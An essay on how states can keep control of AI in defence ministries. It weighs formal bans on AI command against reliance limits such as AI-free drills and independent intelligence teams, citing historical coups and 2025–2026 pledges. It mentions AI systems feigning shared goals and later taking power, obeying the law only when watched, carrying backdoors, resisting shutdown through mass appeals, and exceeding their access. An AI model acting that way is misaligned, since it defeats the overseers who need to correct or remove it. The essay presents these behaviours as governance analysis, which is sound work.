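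Japan is the most striking case because its emperors had lacked real power for so long. In January 1868 troops from several domains, led by Satsuma, seized the palace gates in Kyoto, and the court proclaimed that the young emperor would rule again. When the shogun's much larger army marched on the city, forces from Satsuma and Chōshū raised the imperial banner, which made their opponents rebels against the throne. One of the shogun's allies shut its castle gates to his retreating troops, another fired on them, and the shogun fled to Edo. The banner was not the only reason he lost the war, since his enemies were also better led.

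The Merovingian crown eventually lost its usefulness, but the Japanese emperor's title kept its force through centuries of rule by others. This supports the hope that a minister's neglected right to command could one day help people remove an AI system, though the minister might not gain power as a result. The emperor's title helped overthrow a regime, but he was fifteen, and most of the power went to the men, largely from Satsuma and Chōshū, who governed in his name.

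### Machines that obey the lawful commander

The Italian police, Major Remer and the shogun's allies responded to titles because they were people with something to lose. An AI system will respond to them only if someone builds it to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes work should serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

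Fear of punishment restrains human officials, but it can't restrain a program. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) illustrate this in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* with Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders commandos to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and could face criminal charges if they obeyed. A team of AI agents trained only for loyalty might carry out the order. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a specified test, that they follow the law.

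AI agents currently have no legal duties, since such duties apply only to persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. Their proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes an agent has its own obligation to obey the law, whatever its principal wants.

With agents like these, it would matter much more whom the law names as commander. Suppose separate AI systems handle the ministry's payments, fuel, electricity and police, and all of them follow the law. While the minister is the lawful commander, a general who turns the army against her gets no fuel or pay. If she orders the command system shut down, the electricity system cuts its power. After parliament puts the command system in charge and takes away her right to overrule it, the electricity system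 would refuse her order to shut it down, and the police system might report her for giving it. Human clerks might have helped her anyway if they thought the law was a disaster.

Law-following AI could therefore give a state strong protection before a formal handover of authority, but make the handover much harder to resist afterwards. The danger is greatest if no human can reverse the handover. If parliament can still repeal the act that authorized it, the AI systems should obey the repeal as readily as they obeyed the act.

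AI companies have begun to write similar instructions. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave and asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Anthropic's official processes get the final say on safety because current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude, not because of any special wisdom on Anthropic's part. If a model reasoned this way, a change in who was legally responsible for it could change whose corrections it accepted.

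However, the constitution says Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It also says that laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power or may change to allow them. A model following this guidance might refuse to help enforce a grant of absolute command, even one passed by parliament. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, not every specialised one, and it describes what the company is aiming for, which is weaker evidence than how a model behaves in a crisis.

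Even a system designed to obey the law needs a way to determine what the law is. During a constitutional crisis, two people may both claim to be president, each with a respectable legal argument. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also ask whether requiring executive-branch agents to follow the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret it for that branch. They think there are good arguments that it wouldn't. If courts disagreed with them, a president could comply with the requirement by telling his agents that whatever he ordered was legal.

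### Seizing power from the highest office

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, describes a scenario in which an army buys robots to replace its soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state argues, reasonably, that the robots should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. Under pressure to deploy quickly, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first. The robots will then obey illegal orders in some circumstances, including orders that enable a coup.

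Forethought notes that even dictators have always relied on other people, and that human reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. Robot guards with no opinions of their own would remove that check. They wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

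No AI system receives formal authority in this scenario, so a ban on handing authority to AI wouldn't have prevented it. Strictly, this doesn't contradict the threshold view, which predicts only that people won't lose control to an AI, because here they lose it to their own president. Forethought adds that if the robots were only pretending to share the president's goals, they might later take power from him too.

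The scenario still shows how much power a formal position can give. A colonel who asked for a private army of robots would cause alarm, but the head of state's office already entitles him to give the army orders. Forethought's remedies are largely rules about human offices. It recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need the approval of several senior ones. It also recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers, in case one has built in a secret loyalty.

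AI could also help more traditional plotters. If most officers ask the same system for advice, someone who hacks it could have it tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. That would do much of what seizing the radio station did in Singh's account. It might not work quite as well, because officers who get the message privately can't see that the others have received it too. The plotters would have to make the system tell them this, and persuade them to believe it.

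### Knowing when to dismiss a system

The right to dismiss a system is useless to a minister who doesn't know that anything is wrong. The king of Italy could hear the bombs falling on Rome, but a minister whose only reports come from the system she ought to dismiss may get no such warning.

A defender of the threshold view can reply that a minister, unlike a court, doesn't need proof and can usually stop using an adviser on a hunch. A newly elected government might replace a system just because the last government chose it. A minister can also suspend a system for a week and see whether the reports she gets from people match the ones it gave her. Her formal authority lets her act on little evidence, whereas a mutineer needs enough to persuade the others.

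This reply is stronger when the system has failed than when it seems to be doing well. If the army is well supplied and the border is quiet, dismissing the system looks reckless, and the minister will probably have to explain her decision to voters. Victor Emmanuel waited almost twenty-one years for a suitable moment to dismiss Mussolini, even though he had plenty of other sources of information.

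### Finding people who will obey

The minister also needs somebody to carry out the dismissal, and she would have nobody if automated forces disobeyed her, as Christiano describes. A formal title attracts helpers, as it did in Italy, but only if people are still physically able to help.

The best reply is that AI systems will still need human workers for some time, and those workers can stop working. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra defines this as the point when AI systems, with their robots, mines, power plants and chip factories, could maintain themselves and keep expanding without human labour, even if a plague killed everyone.

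Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10 per cent, expects it to take about fifty, and thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. Much of their disagreement concerns robots. Lee thinks robot bodies still fall well short of human ones in dexterity, durability and cost, while Cotra suspects that the main limit is the software that controls them.

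Cotra is interested in self-sufficiency mainly because AI systems seem to need it before they could wipe out humanity. But it also matters for political control, because an AI government that still needed people would have to keep them working. Lee gives an example of the damage people could do by leaving. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in their workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, since automating chip production would be very profitable.

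People can be needed without being in charge, however, as slaves were on plantations. Lee himself describes a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and each person wears a camera and an earpiece that tells them exactly what to do. He thinks such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots could affordably replace those people, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

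Workers have to stop together to use their leverage, so they face the same coordination problem as Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers. An engineer who walks out of a power plant alone loses her job, and someone else keeps the plant running. She needs to know that the others will walk out too. A minister who still holds formal authority can publicly call on all of them to stop work, and the law can protect them when they do. After a formal handover, the same appeal could be a crime, so workers would find their leverage harder to use even though the machines depended on them just as much.

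### Power that people grant and power that AI takes

A misaligned system might ignore the law altogether, as the German army did in Italy. Italian policemen had obeyed the king's order, but in September 1943 German troops freed Mussolini, and Hitler installed him as the head of a puppet state in the north.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to doubt that an AI system would ever have its own army and so be able to ignore the law. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, and argue that people can limit its power even as its capability grows. Organisations are cautious when mistakes could do serious harm, so a system usually has to prove itself on small decisions before anyone trusts it with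 large ones. Its owners can also restrict its access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down. On this view, how dangerous AI becomes depends mostly on how much power people grant it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about as close as the recent literature comes to the threshold view, but they mean much more by power than formal authority. A password, a budget and a connection to the fuel depots all give a system power, and a ministry can grant each without asking parliament. Their argument therefore supports monitoring a system's permissions more than waiting for a vote to give it formal command.

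The argument also assumes that AI systems stay within their permissions. In 2026, AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems, which is good evidence that withholding permission doesn't by itself keep a system out. The incidents are weak evidence about political takeover, because the agents weren't governing anything and people could still shut them down.

Training a system to follow the law may not solve the problem either. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that it is hard to make AI reliably obey any set of rules written in ordinary language. A system might follow the law only while somebody is watching, or contain a backdoor that lets a user switch off its legal limits with a secret phrase. It could also do a good deal of harm without breaking any law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for AI systems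 that act at superhuman speed or scale. If the law let the ministry's system appeal against a shutdown order, for example, it might file ten thousand appeals in a morning.

Defenders of the threshold view can also reply that a formal handover changes how people behave even if the system doesn't care about the law. A rogue system without formal authority would have to deceive or coerce the people it still needed, but once it had that authority, it could rely on conscientious officials to pay its bills and arrest people trying to shut it down.

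## Where a red line should be drawn

Granting an AI system legal command makes it harder to remove, which is a reason to forbid the grant. But a ministry can lose its officers and quartermasters years before anyone proposes such a grant. A state that wants to keep control has to choose which act or condition to forbid, and that choice depends partly on which prohibitions people can enforce.

### What makes a prohibition work

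A good red line has five properties:

- **Clear:** people can tell in advance which acts cross it.
- **Observable:** someone outside the ministry can find out whether the ministry has crossed it.
- **Early enough:** people can still repair the damage when they discover a breach.
- **Enforceable:** somebody has the means to respond and a reason to do so.
- **Hard to evade by small steps:** no series of minor changes adds up to what the line forbids.

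The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why simple limits tend to hold better than matters of degree. The main powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other's armies. They could hardly talk to each other, but "no gas" was a rule both sides could recognise without guessing. If they had tried to allow gas only in defence or only against soldiers, each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and then argue about what counted as defence.

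A numerical limit has no such natural stopping place. If a ministry may let AI draft 40 per cent of its orders, nobody will resign when the share reaches 41 per cent. Schelling described a child told to stay out of the water who sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. His parents never find the moment at which he clearly disobeyed.

In August 2012 President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving or in use in Syria would cross a red line. When reports of small attacks followed, his government had to work out whether attacks that small had crossed it.

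A simple red line can still be in the wrong place. "No AI commander" is as simple as "no gas", but a ministry can obey it and still end up with no one who knows how to command.

### What governments have promised

Governments have come closest to a formal line on AI command with nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* says this took more than a year to negotiate. The statement is not legally binding and covers only one kind of decision by two countries. It does not limit AI in the systems used to warn a president of incoming missiles.

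France and Britain have gone further, with a stated policy of keeping humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" means the policy also covers the intelligence a leader receives before deciding.

In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025), the UN General Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. That demand covers much more than the decision to launch. The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons.

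The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France, three of the four governments whose promises the resolution cites, voted against it, as did Russia. General Assembly resolutions are generally not legally binding, though Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition* notes that they can help establish norms. The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session.

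The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation feared that it would lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports that the United States did not attend.

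#### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments. In its account of the leaders' meeting, China added that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification. She regards them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce secrecy between rivals and the risk of accidental escalation.

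The incident channel also needed more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which were serious enough to mention to each other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This commitment would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The declaration that Trump, Xi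 and Vladimir Putin issued on 19 November promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

Even if both leaders confirmed Bessent's account, "major" and "involved" would still be matters of degree. A minister who takes twenty seconds to sign an invasion plan is still "involved" in the decision. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that he also wants red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Melanie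 Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems. Neither government has endorsed these proposals.

#### Campaigns for wider lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. Campaigners launched it in September 2025 with signatures from more than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organisations. The call let governments choose the lines, though its organisers suggested, for example, a ban on delegating nuclear launch to AI. The call is not binding, and governments had not reached such an agreement by late November 2026.

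That month, a UN conference on conventional weapons agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos* explains that the conference decides by consensus, so one country can block a stricter text.

Nuclear arms control is in no better condition. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. Yet it suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. One reason, from Schelling's argument, is that "no AI may launch a nuclear weapon" is as simple as "no gas". Another is that hardly any government is known to want an AI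 with launch authority, so governments give up little by promising not to allow it. For the same reason, their willingness to promise this is weak evidence that they would accept a limit on something they do want.

### Proposals to limit reliance

Moon and Boudreaux propose three limits that would take effect before any formal handover. Policymakers would set a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. Governments would track over time who has the power to decide, because individual changes may not look alarming. Organisations would test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would depend on keeping the necessary expertise and institutions.

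A minimum requirement for human participation needs careful wording, because rules that sound similar can allow different numbers of AI members. On a five-member committee that needs four votes to act, a rule that no decision may pass without a human vote allows up to three AI members, while a rule that humans must be able to act without AI votes allows only one. Neither rule would help much if the human members voted as the AI system advised.

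Niu would add "auditable friction", which means slowing the work at points where officials might otherwise approve it without thinking, and keeping a record that others can inspect. For important decisions, the system would list the documents it used and those it found but excluded, with reasons. If the minister asked about a neighbour's troops, the customs officer's note that the neighbour had stopped exporting diesel might appear on the second list, marked as off topic. An inspector who found forty such notes there would know that the system was ignoring economic signs of war.

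Before approving a high-stakes draft, the minister would have to wait, ask for more evidence or write down her reasons. Each draft would come with a case against it and a record of how the disagreement was resolved. Niu would also give a separate office the power to block new versions of the system, so that the people trying to improve its scores don't judge its safety. That office would have to point to releases it had delayed or stopped.

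Niu's list of excluded documents can include only documents the software found, so it would omit a report that nobody entered into the system. The waiting period doesn't guarantee review, because a busy minister can wait an hour without reading anything.

Properly checking all thirty of the ministry's daily drafts would take sixty hours of work a day, or about eight full-time officers. A defence ministry can afford that, but it would find it harder to keep eight officers who are good enough to find mistakes and who still expect to find them after a year of correct drafts.

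### Four lines in the defence ministry

Four candidate red lines cover most of these proposals. Two forbid formally granting power to AI, and two require the ministry to keep some independence from it.

| Candidate | Clear | Observable | Early enough | Enforceable | Hard to evade by small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI commander | Yes | Yes, unless the grant is secret | No | Yes, if someone outside the government can go to court | No, a human can sign every draft |
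| No AI nuclear launch authority | Mostly | Barely, because states hide their command systems | Yes for a launch, no for wider reliance | Mainly by each state against itself | No, AI can still supply the warning and the options |
| Tested ability to run the ministry for a fixed period without AI | Yes, once someone sets the tasks and pass mark | Yes for inspectors, much less for foreigners | Yes, if the pass mark is high | Yes at home, through the budget | Fairly, because the test measures accumulated losses |
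| Independent human source of intelligence | Only with a definition of "independent" | Yes for inspectors, hardly for foreigners | Yes | Yes at home, through the budget | Not very, since analysts can start using AI |

#### No AI commander

In the ministry's story, a ban on AI commanders would give no warning until somebody introduced the final bill, after the quartermasters had already retired.

The ban would also need to cover a law like Australia's visa provision that left the minister as commander in name only. A better rule, and nearly as simple, would be that no military order is binding unless a named person has approved that specific order. This would prohibit a law that gave the system's orders automatic effect without calling the system a commander.

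This rule is awkward for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles in seconds. The law could let a named officer approve their use for a fixed place and time. But somebody would have to decide how large the place and how long the time may be, so the rule would again depend on a judgment of degree.

#### No AI nuclear launch authority

This line would never give warning if the ministry has no nuclear weapons. Even a ministry with nuclear weapons could pass through all four stages without crossing it, provided parliament excluded nuclear launch from the system's command.

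It makes sense to forbid giving AI the authority to launch missiles because a missile strike cannot be undone, whereas a parliament can repeal a bad grant of authority over fuel depots. That reason holds even though we cannot tell from the prohibition who runs the rest of the ministry.

#### A period without AI

Suppose the ministry has to work without AI for two weeks every year, a drill that would take up about 4 per cent of its time. During the second stage, the colonel would then have discovered in front of an inspector that nobody on her staff could write an order, and she would have had a deadline to correct the problem.

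How early the drill gives warning depends mostly on the pass mark. Suppose the ministry starts with 100 quartermasters, each of whom can handle 1 per cent of its normal supplies by hand, and 20 leave each year after the system takes over. As before, each one who remains can train one recruit a year:

| Share of normal supplies the drill requires | First failure | Quartermasters left | Years to get back to 100 |
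|---|---|---|---|
| All | Year 1 | 80 | 0.3 |
| Half | Year 3 | 40 | 1.3 |
| A fifth | Year 5 | 0 | no recovery by this method |

With the lowest pass mark, the ministry passes the drill every year until its last quartermaster has gone. The same drill can therefore be a leading or a lagging indicator, depending on the pass mark. An army may not need all its normal supplies in an emergency, so setting the pass mark at half of them could be a reasonable compromise, but only if the ministry expects at least sixteen months' warning of a war.

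The drill also has to outlast existing supplies. If the depots already hold ten days of fuel, a one-week drill shows only that people can hand it out. The staff also need to face an unfamiliar problem. Otherwise, they could ask the system for two weeks of plans the day before it is switched off.

Moon and Boudreaux's reversibility test is close to this, and it has a great advantage over counting AI drafts because nobody has to decide which small replacement was one too many. If fifty minor changes have together left the staff unable to move a brigade, the drill will show it, even if each change looked harmless.

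#### An independent source of intelligence

This line could give warning as early as the first stage, when the minister begins to rely on summaries. The ministry would keep a team that receives the original reports, doesn't use the system and can write to the minister directly. If the team's account differed from the summary, she would learn that something was wrong.

If a small team reads 40 of the 400 reports that arrive each night, chosen at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of seeing any particular one, so it will probably miss a single note about diesel. But if one such note arrives every night for two weeks, the team has about a 77 per cent chance of reading at least one. Random checking is therefore better at finding a persistent bias than a single omission.

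The team can't replace the drill, because it wouldn't notice that the quartermasters had left. It would also lose its value if its members quietly started asking the same system what to look for. An inspector could forbid AI tools in their office, but would find it harder to stop the people who write the original reports from using them.

### Keeping the human signature

The obvious objection to a formal line is that a ministry can keep requiring a human signature while changing everything else. The American and Chinese promise about nuclear weapons is an example of this danger. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in the Straits Times' report on the experts' proposals, wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, which they could do without breaking their promise. Fifteen months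 is too short to judge the promise's effect, but it hasn't stopped the change.

Defenders of a formal line have a good argument when a ministry can still function. Because the minister's signature is required, she can lawfully refuse to sign, and her subordinates have a lawful reason to obey her refusal. A ban on formal authority for AI preserves both, even if she signs every draft for ten years.

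A line could also clarify which abilities the ministry must protect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless states clearly define which decisions must remain with humans. If the law reserves the decision to attack another country for humans, for instance, the ministry has to keep people who can judge whether the attack would succeed. A general duty of "human involvement" gives it much less guidance.

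The defenders' reply is weaker once those people have left. Parliament could require the minister to write her own reasons before signing, as Niu suggests, but the system could write those too. A stricter rule would require her to compare the system's draft with one her staff wrote without AI. The formal line would then be a limit on reliance, because the ministry couldn't comply without keeping the staff.

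### Staying able to work without AI

Critics can fairly object that a law against depending too much on AI would be too vague to be useful. A drill avoids much of this problem by testing for dependence, but someone still has to choose the tasks, and officials who expect to fail have a reason to choose easy ones. An inspector who answers to parliament should set the drill, and shouldn't tell the ministry in advance which tasks it will include.

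Competition is a more serious difficulty. Niu accepts that organisations under competitive pressure are unlikely to slow themselves down, and looks to public procurement standards and regulation to slow them. That could work between companies supplying one government, but no regulator has authority over two rival armies. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will keep meaningful agency only if a global security architecture first provides enough stability between competitors. If that is right, a ministry that fears an attack next month will cancel its drill.

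But drills, unlike checking every draft by hand, don't slow an army down every day. An army that can fight without AI has an advantage if an enemy disables its systems, whether or not the enemy holds drills too. In the game between two neighbouring states, each gained one point by relying on AI. Suppose an annual drill loses the state a tenth of a point, and there is a one-in-ten chance each year that an attack or fault disables the system. The drill is worth holding if it would save more than one point when that happens. A state might therefore hold drills out of self-interest, without a treaty and without knowing whether its neighbour does the same.

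Airlines provide a modest precedent. Pilots fly with automation most of the time, but regulators make them pass regular simulator checks that include emergencies such as an engine failure. Airlines compete hard on price and still pay for the checks, because a pilot who fails can't fly passengers until he passes. The comparison makes the task look a little easier for ministries than it is, because a war is much harder to simulate than an engine failure.

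The selfish argument for drills, however, covers only the ability to take over. A ministry could pass its drill every year and spend the other fifty weeks approving whatever the system proposed. The minister would then have an alternative she never used, but that is still much better than having none, because she could reject a bad draft and expect her staff to produce another.

### Combining the two kinds of line

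The minister needs both a formal line and a limit on reliance, because they protect different things. Suppose the ministry fails its drill in the third year, with forty quartermasters left. If she is still the lawful commander, she can order them to train recruits, and they have to obey. If parliament has already put the system in command, it may calculate that the training is a waste of money, and its refusal will be binding. With a formal line but no drill, she could order the training but wouldn't know it was urgent.

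Giving an AI system binding command should be forbidden outright, but a failed drill is better used as a trigger, like the one for Sahm's automatic payments to individuals in a recession. For example, the law could automatically release money for recruits and stop the ministry from automating any more of its work until it passes a drill. A ministry that failed because half its staff had influenza would have to delay further automation by a few months, but that is acceptable because nobody would have to prove wrongdoing to trigger these measures.

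Combining a formal line with drills has a political risk. Formal lines are easy to announce, so a government might ban AI commanders and then tell anyone who asked for drills that it had dealt with the problem. Campaigners who spend years winning the ban may have little influence left to ask for anything else. This is a reason to put the ban and the drills in the same law where possible.

International agreements will probably have to cover the simple prohibitions and leave the tests to domestic law. One government can check whether another has published a law or a pledge, but it can't expect to watch the other's officers run a war plan by hand, because the drill would reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

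In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act in the US Senate. Together, the bills are meant to preserve human accountability and judgment and to protect human skills as the military adopts AI (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). Congress had passed neither by late November.

Parliament could still ban AI commanders in ten years, if it is still free to. Drills are harder to postpone because they rely on people, such as quartermasters, who have done the whole job by hand. A ministry that holds its first drill now can still use those people, but once they have retired, Parliament can't replace their experience by passing a law.
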